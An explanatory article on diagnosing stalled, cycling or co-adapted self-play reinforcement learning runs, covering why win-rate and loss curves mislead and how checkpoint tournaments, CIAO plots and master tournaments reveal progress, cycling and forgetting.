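# Diagnosing Stalled or Degenerate Self-Play Training by Comparing Checkpoints

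## What is self-play, and in what ways can it stop working?

Self-play trains an artificial agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, today usually a neural network. Engineers save frozen copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint's generation is its position in the sequence of checkpoints from a run, and all the checkpoints from one run form a lineage.

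Arthur Samuel's checkers program used self-play in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero later did the same. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it outperformed the earlier AlphaGo program that had beaten the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers also apply self-play to simulated robots and language models.

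Self-play is appealing partly because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, attributes the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training to this property, since the examples run from easy to hard without anyone having to sort them. The same property makes self-play hard to monitor, because an agent that wins half its games against itself may be improving quickly or not at all.

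### The training loop

A self-play run repeats four steps.

1. The training program picks an opponent from the opponent pool, the set of policies available for this purpose.
2. The current policy plays a batch of games against that opponent, and the program records the situations, the actions and the results.
3. A learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions which led to good results become more likely.
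4. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, which may join the pool, and the loop starts again.

According to Plaat, each iteration of AlphaGo Zero's training loop used 25,000 games, with 1,600 simulated continuations before every move, and the network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. Whether a checkpoint joins the pool depends on the system. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best agent found so far. This requires a promotion gate, a rule that accepts a new checkpoint only if it beats the current one by a set margin.

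Many of the differences between self-play methods lie in step 1. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main schemes. When generation *i* is training, vanilla self-play always uses generation *i* − 1 as the opponent. Fictitious self-play picks each of the *i* − 1 earlier generations with equal probability, 1/(*i* − 1). A third scheme samples evenly from only the recent generations, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much of the older history to leave out.

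Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, chooses opponents according to how often the current policy beats them. An opponent that the policy beats with probability *x* gets a weight such as (1 − *x*)^*p*. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the policy beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, so the harder opponent is chosen 25 times as often. The self-play win rate in the training log therefore depends on how opponents are chosen as well as on the policy's skill.

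### Strength, best response and equilibrium

Most of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then in a symmetric game a policy's expected score against an exact copy of itself is 0, however well or badly it plays.

Strength in a game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. All policies can then be ranked in a single order, and a policy that beats the latest one ranks above it. Strength is cyclic where this fails. Rock loses to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock, so none of the three ranks above the others. Real games tend to mix the two, with many levels of skill from beginner to expert and, at points along that range, styles that beat one another in a cycle.

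A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, each player must choose randomly, playing each move with probability one third.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) states the hope behind self-play as a question: "if we keep improving, surely we will end up with an optimal policy?" The same work describes improvement against the latest opponent as central to several famous successes, including TD-Gammon. The reasoning is sound in a transitive game as long as the learning algorithm keeps finding something that beats the last version, but it fails in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that starts with rock learns paper,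 then scissors, then rock again, so it returns to its original strategy after three steps even though it beat its predecessor at each one.

Training against a longer history of policies helps prevent cycling. *InnateCoder* (2025) contrasts iterated best response, which trains against the latest policy alone, with fictitious play, which trains against a mixture of all earlier policies and can find the optimal policy even in cyclic games. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), naive self-play cycled on a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors, while sampling opponents evenly from the full history did not. The paper recommends full-history sampling for cyclic games, provided the run has enough computing time.

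Zhang and colleagues also work through the double oracle method, which computes an equilibrium among the policies found so far and then adds a best response to it. Starting from rock, it adds paper and then scissors. Once all three are in the collection, the equilibrium becomes the even mixture and the cycle ends.

Equilibrium is one of several possible goals for self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper wins every game. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* treats equilibrium as the reasonable target of self-play. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) aim instead for the highest average performance against all possible opponents, and object that equilibrium policies need not perform well. Anyone comparing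 checkpoints has to choose between these two goals before judging whether a later checkpoint is better.

### Local, historical and global progress

Much of the vocabulary for describing self-play and its failures comes from competitive coevolution, a method in which two populations, such as simulated predators and prey, evolve against each other. An individual's fitness, the score that decides whether it reproduces, depends on which opponents it faces. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) calls this fitness subjective, in contrast to an objective fitness that would, in principle, combine the results of all possible encounters. It traces the typical failures of coevolution to the uncertain link between subjective and objective fitness.

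Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, his doctoral thesis, starts from the word "better". Suppose that A can beat every opponent except Z, and that Z can beat nobody except A. Z wins the direct match, yet hardly anyone would want a training run to end with Z. To compare two policies one has to play both against a common set of opponents, and to say how the results add up to a verdict. The choice of that set gives progress three meanings, which Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, sets apart:

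- Local progress: the new policy does better than its ancestors against the current opponents.
- Historical progress: it does better than its ancestors against the opponents that the run has met so far.
- Global progress: it does better than its ancestors against all possible opponents.

All three compare how the new policy and its ancestors perform against the same other opponents. A direct match between the new policy and an ancestor is a different test, and the case of A and Z shows why the two tests should be kept separate.

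Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the first two kinds of progress. If everybody currently plays rock, switching from rock to paper is local progress, because the score against current opponents rises from 0 to 1. But it isn't historical progress, because paper averages 0 against a history of equal parts rock, paper and scissors, just as rock did.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, restate the distinction and give a way to measure each kind of progress. They measure local progress by playing agents against opponents from the generations just before them, and historical progress by playing agents against opponents from earlier generations in general. Global progress can't be measured directly because nobody can assemble all possible opponents. They estimate it by playing agents against opponents from independent runs, which the agents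 have never met, and treat results against later generations of the same run as a further indication.

Historical progress is not reliable evidence of global progress. In a 1998 experiment that Miconi discusses at length, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator and prey robots either against the other side's current champion or against a "hall of fame" that also included its former champions. The hall-of-fame robots were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to the robots that had evolved without the hall of fame. Simione and Nolfi's explanation is that the hall-of-fame robots overfitted to the opponents in the archive and generalised poorly to others. Miconi compares treating historical progress as global progress to using the training set as a test set.

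Agents trained against a historical archive can still develop general skill. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four algorithms on a predator-and-prey task, including one that used a plain archive of past champions, and all four made global progress in the long run, though at very different rates. Even so, an agent's success against the archive is weak evidence that it has general skill.

### How an arms race can end

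The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave this escalation its usual name, an evolutionary arms race. An adaptation on one side, such as faster predators, creates pressure for a counter-adaptation on the other. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) lists four ways such a race can end, and each has a counterpart in self-play.

Self-play can stall when one side wins every game, because no difference in results remains to learn from. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) calls this a loss of gradient. The risk is mainly in games with two distinct roles, such as attacker and defender, because a policy that plays a recent copy of itself always has a closely matched opponent. Miconi adds that a graded score can let learning continue where a bare win or loss would not, since two policies that both lose may still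 lose by different margins.

Alternatively, one side may reach an optimum and prevent the other from reaching its own, as in a game that the first player can always win. Both sides may also settle into a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees do in Dawkins and Krebs's example. In a competitive game, neither player would then gain from any small change, although far better play exists.

The last possibility is that the race cycles indefinitely, even though each switch in strategy improves results against the current opponent. Simione and Nolfi show how this can happen with four strategies. Population 1 plays A, which beats population 2's strategy B. Population 2 switches to C, which beats A, and population 1 responds with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so population 2 returns to B, and population 1 returns to A.

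Simione and Nolfi report that cycling was the most frequent outcome of competitive coevolution experiments up to 2019. Much of that work used small controllers on pursuit tasks, so the finding is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate for large neural networks. It does show that mutual adaptation alone does not necessarily produce general improvement. Continued escalation is possible, but a designer usually has to arrange for it.

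### Seven states behind a flat curve

When a run's self-play win rate stays near one half and its reward has stopped rising, the run may be in any of the following states.

| State of the run | What it looks like in play |
|---|---|
| Steady mutual improvement | Both sides find new tactics and new answers at about the same pace, and the latest checkpoint handles old opponents better than its ancestors did. |
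| Plateau | Checkpoints from far apart in the run play much the same game, mistakes included, and split their matches evenly. |
| Cycling | The agent drops a strategy, and later takes it up again once the answer to it has disappeared from the opponents' play. |
| Forgetting | A late checkpoint loses to an old opponent or an old trick that an earlier checkpoint could beat. |
| Co-adaptation | The training partners play fluently against each other, and the same policies blunder against a stranger. |
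| Shared passive habit | Both players keep their distance or wait out the clock, and few games reach a decision by force. |
| True optimum | The policy plays so well that no opponent can gain anything further against it, and there is nothing left to learn. |

Several of these problems can occur at once. Every cycle of the kind Simione and Nolfi describe involves forgetting, since an old strategy could not return if the opponents still remembered how to beat it. Forgetting also happens without a cycle. Updates to a network may erase a skill that the agent no longer needs against its current opponents, and the agent may never recover it.

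Co-adaptation is the hardest of the seven to notice during a run, because local progress continues and historical progress may too. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020), which trained attackers and defenders in a simulated computer network, warns that an agent can fit its current opponent so closely that it becomes ineffective against others. Its remedy was to draw opponents from a pool of past policies, but such a pool may still be narrow. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that vanilla self-play does not cover enough of the possible strategies in large games. The developers therefore trained agents with three battle styles and matched them against one another.

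A shared passive habit is often a mutual local optimum. If both fighters in a simulated bout hang back, the first to attack may only expose itself, so neither learns to attack. Reward shaping, which gives extra reward for intermediate events, can make the habit worse if it rewards staying safe more than winning.

The plateau and the true optimum are the easiest pair to confuse, because in both the policy has stopped changing in any way that matters, and old and new checkpoints score about evenly against each other. They differ in whether some opponent, perhaps one the run has never produced, could still do better against the policy than it could against equilibrium play. The policy's exploitability is the size of that advantage, and matches between checkpoints from the same run can miss it entirely.

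## Why can loss and reward curves miss a stall?

A self-play run usually logs the win rate in training games, the reward per game and the losses that the learning algorithm minimises. Because the opponent changes along with the learner, these curves can rise, fall or stay level for reasons that have little to do with strength. A falling loss or a rising reward is therefore a less reliable sign of progress than in most machine learning.

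### The 50% identity

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy's expected reward against an exact copy of itself is 0 at any level of skill. If the first player's expected reward is *E*, the second player's is −*E* because the game is zero-sum. But the second player's expected reward is also *E*, because the players are identical and have the same options, so *E* must be 0. Wins and losses are therefore equally likely, and without draws the win rate is 50%. In games such as chess, where moving first helps, the result holds for the average over both seats if the policy plays each equally often.

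Draws lower both copies' win rates equally. If a share *d* of the games ends in a draw, an agent's win rate against a copy of itself is (1 − *d*)/2. The tabletop-game experiments in *PyTAG* (2024) show how misleading the self-play win rate can be. In tic-tac-toe, it fell to nearly zero because the agents were getting better, and by the end of training the agent drew about 90% of its games against a search program. In Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck, the self-play win rate stayed near 50%, but the agent won about 30% of its games against the search program and showed no visible improvement during training.

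Most runs also use older opponents, so the agent's win rate can move away from 50%, but often not far. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a unit of an online course, describes a setting that fixes the share of games played against the latest policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against the latest policy and 20% against past versions. Without draws, its expected win rate over all these games is 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 times its win rate against past versions. That total ranges from 40% if the agent always loses to past versions to 60% if it always beats them.

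Reward has the same weakness. *ELO Rating System*, a page in the documentation for the Unity game engine's training tools, warns that cumulative reward may not be a meaningful measure of progress in adversarial games because it depends on the opponent's skill. The page instead recommends Elo ratings, which estimate relative skill from match results.

### What the losses measure

Policy-gradient algorithms make well-rewarded actions more likely by minimising a loss. In its simplest form, this loss is the negative average of each chosen action's log-probability times the reward for the whole game. When a policy plays an exact copy of itself and there are no draws, half the rewards are +1 and half are −1. The two halves cancel unless the policy gave systematically different probabilities to the moves in won games and lost games. The loss can therefore be near zero whether the policy plays like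 a beginner or an expert.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, gives a more general reason to ignore this curve. The loss has the right slope at the current policy, so one small step along that slope should improve the expected reward, but the value of the loss does not estimate that reward. Further steps on the same batch of games can lower the loss while performance collapses. The chapter recommends watching the average return instead, but in self-play that measure has the defect Unity describes.

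Many systems also train a value network, which predicts the result of the game from the current position. Plaat gives the loss of AlphaGo Zero as (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p* + *c*‖θ‖². The first term compares the predicted result *v* with the actual result *z*, which is +1 or −1. The second term, the policy loss, falls as the network's move probabilities *p* get closer to the probabilities π from the search. The last term penalizes large network weights. The search relies on the network, so a low policy loss mainly means that the network can predict the results of its own search.

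The target for the value loss changes during training. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) defines AlphaZero's value prediction as the expected outcome under its current policy. A position that wins against a beginner may lose against a better player, so its correct value changes as the opponent learns. A new tactic can raise the value loss because old predictions no longer hold. If both players stop changing, the network can catch up and the loss falls, so the curve can look smoother and more reassuring during a stall than during progress.

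Even a perfect predictor has a value loss above zero when the outcome is uncertain. If the result *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the best prediction is the expected result, *v*. Its average squared error is 1 − *v*², because *z*² is always 1. That error is 0.36 when the player to move wins 90% of the time (*v* = 0.8) and rises to 1 when the chances are even (*v* = 0). Beginners often lose through early blunders, after which the winner is easy to predict. As players improve, games can stay even for longer, which raises the lowest achievable loss.

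Draws instead lower the smallest possible error, which is 1 − *d* − *v*² when a draw has probability *d* and is scored as 0. If every game is a draw, this minimum is zero. Two agents that have learned to avoid each other could therefore have a very low value loss.

*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) compares losses with playing strength in small versions of board games, using eight runs for each version of the loss. In Connect Four on a 5 × 5 board, the losses and the Elo ratings both fell. In Othello on a 6 × 6 board, the ratings rose in runs where the losses had stagnated. The paper concludes that losses and ratings are "by no means exchangeable". The ratings came from games within each run, and the paper warns that such ratings are biased, so the Connect Four result is not firm proof that the players got weaker. It is still good evidence that a falling loss is not enough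 to show that players are improving.

### The Red Queen effect

The biologist Leigh Van Valen described a similar problem in 1973. He used fossil records to argue that the probability of extinction within a group stays roughly constant over time (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). His explanation was that species keep adapting, but so do the species they interact with. He named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

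Simione and Nolfi apply the argument to competitive coevolution. If the scores of two populations stay flat, both may have stagnated, or both may be improving at the same rate. If one population's score rises, that population may have improved or its opponents may have got worse. Scores can also stay flat when both populations decline together. Plotting the opponent's score beside the learner's doesn't help in a zero-sum game, because one curve is the mirror image of the other.

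Testing agents against a fixed opponent can reveal improvement that doesn't show up when they play each other. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compares two training methods for the card game GuanDan over ten matched pairs of runs. Agents from both methods became stronger against a frozen earlier policy. In direct matches between the two methods, the difference fluctuated around zero, so those matches alone would not have shown that either agent had improved.

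### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a case in which performance against a fixed opponent collapsed while the self-play win rate stayed level. Two agents, Pink and Green, move at the same time on a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or lock its current tile so that the opponent can never repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh ran 1,000 games between random players to check that the starting positions were fair, and each side won about half.

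Both agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. In the corrected version of the game, the reward at each step had three parts:

- 0.1 times the net change in the agent's tiles
- 0.5 for each new lock
- +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, on the last step only

This reward is not zero-sum, because both agents can collect lock bonuses and paint neutral tiles. Singh calls the game zero-sum, which is true only of winning and losing. Two extra locks add as much reward as a win, and an opponent's locks don't directly reduce the agent's reward. Both agents' reward curves can therefore rise together without either agent becoming more likely to win.

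The first version trained for 84,000 games and then won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that chose actions at random. Singh traced this to five faults in the implementation.

| Fault | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for the result | The agent had no direct signal about winning. | Add +1 or −1 on the last step. |
| A bonus for all existing locks at every step | Five locks at step 50 earned about 50 points over the rest of the game, and total rewards reached ±10,000. | Pay only for new locks, which brings totals to between 5 and 30. |
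| Credit assigned from whole-game returns with a discount of 0.99 per step | A reward on the last step counted for only 8% of its value at the first. | Use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which draws on value predictions to assign credit over about 20 steps. |
| Inputs on different scales | Positions from 0 to 9 entered the network beside a step counter from 0 to 250. | Scale all inputs to between 0 and 1. |
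| Winner decided by total reward | The faulty lock bonus corrupted the recorded results. | Count the tiles. |

The last fault shows that a logged win rate can be wrong. After the repairs, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent at game 8,000. By game 12,000 it won only 21.6%, worse than the version with all five faults. Its win rate against Green, averaged over the latest 100 games, stayed near 50% throughout. The identity did not force this, because Pink and Green were separate networks with separate updates. They stayed evenly matched while at least Pink became much worse against the random opponent.

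Singh calls this "competitive overfitting" and attributes it to co-adaptation. To repair this, Singh replaced Green's actions with random ones in 20% of the training games. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Pink then won an average of 77.1% of its games against random play at game 12,000, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range of 55.7% to 93.9%.

Another run produced a better-looking curve but a worse agent. Singh removed the input scaling but kept the other repairs, and Pink's self-play win rate rose to between 97% and 100% by game 8,400. Against random play, the final policy won 12.6% of its games. Pink had most likely learned to beat one bad opponent, which is consistent with the Red Queen argument.

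### How much the collapse establishes

The fall from 73.5% to 21.6% appears to rest on a single run. Chance in the test games probably doesn't explain it, since even 100 games per checkpoint would give a margin of only about ten points either way. But one run isn't enough to establish how often the collapse happens, and with only two measurements it's unclear whether it lasts. In early experiments for *SkyNet* (2026), which trained agents for games with hidden information, win rates swung between 25% and 87.5% between evaluations when each training iteration had only four games. The GuanDan runs also peaked at different times and generally lost their intermediate gains by the end.

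Singh compares the ten repaired runs with the collapsed one and reports a very small p-value. But the test treats 21.6% as a fixed number, so it doesn't account for how much the unrepaired runs might vary. The repaired runs differed from one another by up to 38 points. A stronger experiment would repeat the unrepaired training with the same ten seeds.

Beating random play is also weak evidence of skill. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), the best agent for the card game Big 2 won 90.1% of its games against random play, 64.8% against a greedy player and 43.5% against a stronger scripted player. In *PyTAG*, an agent for Dots and Boxes beat random play every time but lost every game to two players that looked ahead. Failing against random play is therefore more informative than succeeding. Pink's collapse is hard to dismiss, but Pink could score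 77.1% after the repair and still play quite poorly.

The repaired agents played a fifth of their training games against random play, the same opponent used to test them. For the collapsed run, random play was a held-out opponent. The repaired runs therefore show that practice against random play preserves the ability to beat random play. Establishing whether it prevents co-adaptation more generally would require testing against opponents from outside the run.

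The collapsed pair could not have been a Nash equilibrium in terms of wins and losses, although Singh describes it as one between two narrow policies. Green won about half its games against Pink, while a random player won more than three quarters of its games against Pink. Green could therefore have done better by playing randomly, so its policy was not a best response to Pink's. The pair might still have been an equilibrium for the training reward, which also gives credit for tiles and locks, but Singh did not test for that.

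A passive habit shared by both agents could produce the same two win rates. An agent that stands still and keeps choosing the lock action paints very few tiles. Two such agents would split their games, and both would tend to lose to a player that moved at random. Telling this explanation apart from co-adaptation requires watching the games or counting the actions.

### What the other training statistics can show

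Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With five actions, it ranges from zero, when the policy always picks the same one, to ln 5 (about 1.61), when all are equally likely. A very early drop towards zero can be a sign that the agent has stopped exploring. In Singh's ten repaired runs, entropy declined gradually as the policies became more specialised. Entropy does not measure whether that specialisation is useful. In *SkyNet*, two models had similar entropy curves and similar gradient norms, which measure the size of the learning signal, although one model played better. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy has the highest possible entropy, while an agent that cycles through pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors has almost none for most of the run.

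Explained variance compares the value network's errors with the spread of the returns it is trained to predict. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A sudden drop can reveal a broken value network or an abrupt change in play. In Singh's repaired runs, explained variance rose towards 1, but the returns consisted largely of tile and lock rewards, which a network might predict well without being able to predict the winner. GAE also builds the targets partly from the network's own predictions.

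High explained variance is evidence of accurate value predictions only in positions that the agents reach. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position. The agent played optimally, yet its value network made large errors in positions that it had rarely or never visited, sometimes confidently predicting a loss where the player could force a win. Two agents that have adapted to each other can visit a very narrow set of positions, and an unfamiliar opponent may lead the agent outside that set.

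The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how much an update changes the policy. It compares the action probabilities before and after the update. A very large value can indicate unstable training. A value near zero means the policy has almost stopped changing, which can happen on a plateau, at a true optimum or after the learning rate has become too small. A steady value in the normal range does not prove that the agent is improving, because an agent that cycles through the same strategies also keeps changing its policy.

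Checking whether the games still provide a learning signal helps diagnose a stall. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models on automatically generated games, tracks the draw rate and the share of game groups in which every game has the same return. These groups provide no signal when the algorithm scores each game relative to the others in its group. The draw rate stayed between 3% and 15% on the generated games, so draws had not exhausted the signal. According to the paper, a nonzero signal is necessary for learning but does not guarantee improvement.

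Episode length is easy to log but depends heavily on the rules. If more fights run to the time limit, the agents may have become passive, or both may have learned to defend. Shorter games may come from better attacks or worse defence. Better tic-tac-toe players fill the board more often, so their games get longer. In Territory Paint Wars, every game lasts 250 steps, so the episode-length curve would have stayed flat through the improvement, the collapse and the repair.

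OpenAI Five's training program logged a score for each past version of the agent and lowered it whenever the current agent beat that version. When the agent improved quickly, old versions' scores soon fell very low. When progress slowed, a wider range of past versions remained useful opponents. These scores gave a more direct clue to a stall because they compared the agent with its own history, which the win rate against its latest copy cannot do.

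## How is a tournament between checkpoints run and read?

In a checkpoint tournament, frozen checkpoints from different generations of a run play each other, and the results fill a matrix with one row and one column per checkpoint. This compares the run with its own history more systematically than OpenAI Five's scores for its past versions, which came from whatever games the training program happened to schedule. The checkpoints don't learn during these matches, so each column shows results against a fixed opponent, which a training curve can't show.

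### Running the matches

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose checkpoints at regular intervals from the start of the run to the end.
2. Freeze each one, together with any statistics it uses to scale its inputs, and switch off learning.
3. Fix the evaluation settings for all of them: the time limit, the amount of search per move, and whether a policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one.
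4. Draw up a list of starting situations and play each one twice, with the players swapping sides the second time.
5. Play every pair of checkpoints.
6. Record wins, draws and losses separately for each pair and each side.

Choosing checkpoints on a regular schedule is safer than picking those with the highest self-play win rates. In evolutionary studies, each generation contains a whole population, so researchers must also choose which individuals to enter. Many enter only the champion, the individual with the best score in its generation, but Simione and Nolfi entered entire populations of 80.

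The starting situations matter most when policies always take their most probable action. In a game without chance, two such policies play the same game every time they start from the same position, so a hundred games contain no more information than one. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) used an unusually broad set of starts to compare neural networks evolved to control two simulated robots in a duel. The robots gain energy by eating food and lose it by moving, and when they collide, the one with more energy wins. For each comparison, two pieces of food were added to the standard layout in 144 arrangements, and the networks played each arrangement from both sides of the arena. The network that won more of the 288 games counted as superior. Some arrangements favour the robot that starts nearer to the food, and swapping sides gives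 both networks that advantage equally often.

Readers often confuse evenly split wins with draws when a tournament records only scores. If a draw counts as half a win, two checkpoints that each win 50 of 100 games have the same score as two that draw all 100, though the second pair may no longer be playing to win. A matrix of draw rates beside the matrix of scores shows the difference.

A tournament between *k* checkpoints has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, or 54,720 games at 288 games per pair, and doubling the number of checkpoints roughly quadruples the number of games. Adding one checkpoint to a finished matrix of 20 takes 20 more pairings, so a team can extend the matrix while training continues.

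### Three runs that look alike from one step to the next

Suppose five checkpoints, C1 to C5, come from one training run on a symmetric game without draws. Each cell below gives the percentage of games that the row checkpoint wins against the column checkpoint. The last column is the row's average.

In the first run, the agent improves steadily.

| Steady progress | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average |
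|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50 | 40 | 31 | 23 | 16 | 32 |
| C2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 31 | 23 | 41 |
| C3 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 31 | 50 |
| C4 | 77 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 59 |
| C5 | 84 | 77 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 68 |

If each checkpoint beats its predecessor 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 3 to 2, or 1.5. If every further step multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, the win rate over *n* steps is 1.5^*n*/(1 + 1.5^*n*), which is about 69% over two steps, 77% over three and 84% over four. Real runs won't follow the formula exactly, but if strength is transitive and growing, the later checkpoint's win rate should rise as the checkpoints get further apart.

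In the second run, the agent cycles.

| Cycle | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| C2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| C3 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| C4 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| C5 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Every checkpoint again beats its predecessor 60% of the time. Its win rate falls to 55% against the checkpoint two steps back, and it loses more often than it wins against those three or four steps back. C1 beats C5 as often as C5 beats C4, so the next checkpoint in the cycle would play like C1.

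In the third run, the agent has stopped changing in any way that affects results, and the small differences are noise.

| Plateau | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50 | 49 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| C2 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| C3 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| C4 | 50 | 51 | 48 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| C5 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is 50% in all three tables because a policy is evenly matched against a copy of itself. A run that logged only each latest policy's games against itself would record just that diagonal.

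Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it exposes the plateau, where the results stay near 50%. It can't distinguish progress from the cycle, because both runs produce the same four results of 60%. Every new checkpoint in both runs would pass a promotion gate that requires a 55% win rate. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart does distinguish the two runs, because C5 wins 84% of its games against C1 in the progressing run and 40% in the cycling run.

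A single match between distant checkpoints can't always distinguish a cycle from a plateau. If the cycle took four steps instead of five, C5 would have returned to C1's strategy and would break even with it, much as it would on a plateau. Matches over several distances remove the ambiguity. Row averages don't help, since they are about 50% for every checkpoint in both cases.

Forgetting is easiest to see by reading down a column, where the opponent stays the same. In the first table, C3, C4 and C5 beat C2 in 60%, 69% and 77% of their games. If C5 instead beat C2 in only 35% and the rest of the table were unchanged, C5 would have lost the ability to beat C2 while still improving against the other opponents. Forgetting can affect a single cell or a whole block of cells. In a regular cycle, by contrast, checkpoints throughout the matrix lose to ancestors that are the same distance back.

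### The triangle and the square

Cliff and Miller introduced the first widely used plot of this kind in 1995, for simulated pursuers and evaders, and called it CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponents"). After the run has finished, the champion of each generation in one population plays the opposing champions of its own generation and all earlier ones. The results form a triangular grid, with each cell shaded by the size of the victory. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradation, with the largest victories against the oldest opponents. Cycling should produce diagonal bands, because champions beat recent opponents, lose to somewhat older ones and beat still older ones.

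For two populations and 500 generations, one triangle takes 125,250 matches if each champion also plays its contemporary. A single triangle tests only one population against the other's past, so a triangle of late predators against early prey contains no match between an early predator and late prey.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano added the missing half with a master tournament, in which the champion of each generation plays the opposing champions of all generations, including later ones. The results form a square that joins the two populations' triangles along the diagonal. The tournament takes *N*² matches for *N* generations, or 250,000 for 500. In self-play with one policy in a symmetric game, the second triangle adds no information, because C1's results against C5 are C5's results against C1 from the other side.

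Nolfi and Floreano applied the method to a slow predator robot with a camera and a prey robot that could move twice as fast but had only short-range sensors. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps. In each of ten runs, two populations of 100 evolved for 100 generations. If an arms race had produced steady progress, predators would have beaten all earlier prey and prey would have escaped all earlier predators, making the square black on one side of the diagonal and white on the other. In the best of the ten runs, black and white cells were scattered over both halves, and the halves did not differ significantly.

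Their experiment also shows that averaging over runs can hide changes within individual runs. In the best run, the champions' total results against all opponents rose for a while and then dropped suddenly. Similar drops came at different generations in other runs, so the average over the ten runs was flat. Each pair of champions met only once, from a random starting orientation, so some of the scatter in the square was probably luck.

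In a game with two roles, the meaning of a comparison depends on which player stays fixed. Simione and Nolfi ran a master tournament with predators and prey from every 10,000th generation of a 150,000-generation run. Predators scored higher the faster they caught the prey. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Simione and Nolfi count this as historical progress, but the comparison keeps the predators the same and changes the prey, so on its own it shows only that the prey had become harder to catch.

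Finding out whether the predators had improved requires testing different predators against the same prey. Simione and Nolfi did this in a second analysis, using prey from generation 150,000. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against these prey than predators from generation 30,000. None of the predators had trained against such late prey, so practice against them can't explain the improvement. A simpler algorithm that Simione and Nolfi ran for comparison showed no consistent improvement in either analysis, although with five runs per algorithm they could have missed a small gain.

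Even a complete square leaves out opponents from other runs.

### Sampling generations and reading the pattern

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon ran a smaller tournament than the full square to save computing time. They evolved two populations of simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with neural networks to move the joints. In each match, two creatures start on either side of a cube, and the one closer to it when time runs out wins. Each population evolved against the other's current champion for 500 generations. For the tournament, Miconi and Channon took roughly every tenth champion from each population, which gave a 50 × 50 grid. This grid needs 2,500 matches instead of 250,000, so it takes a hundredth of the computing time.

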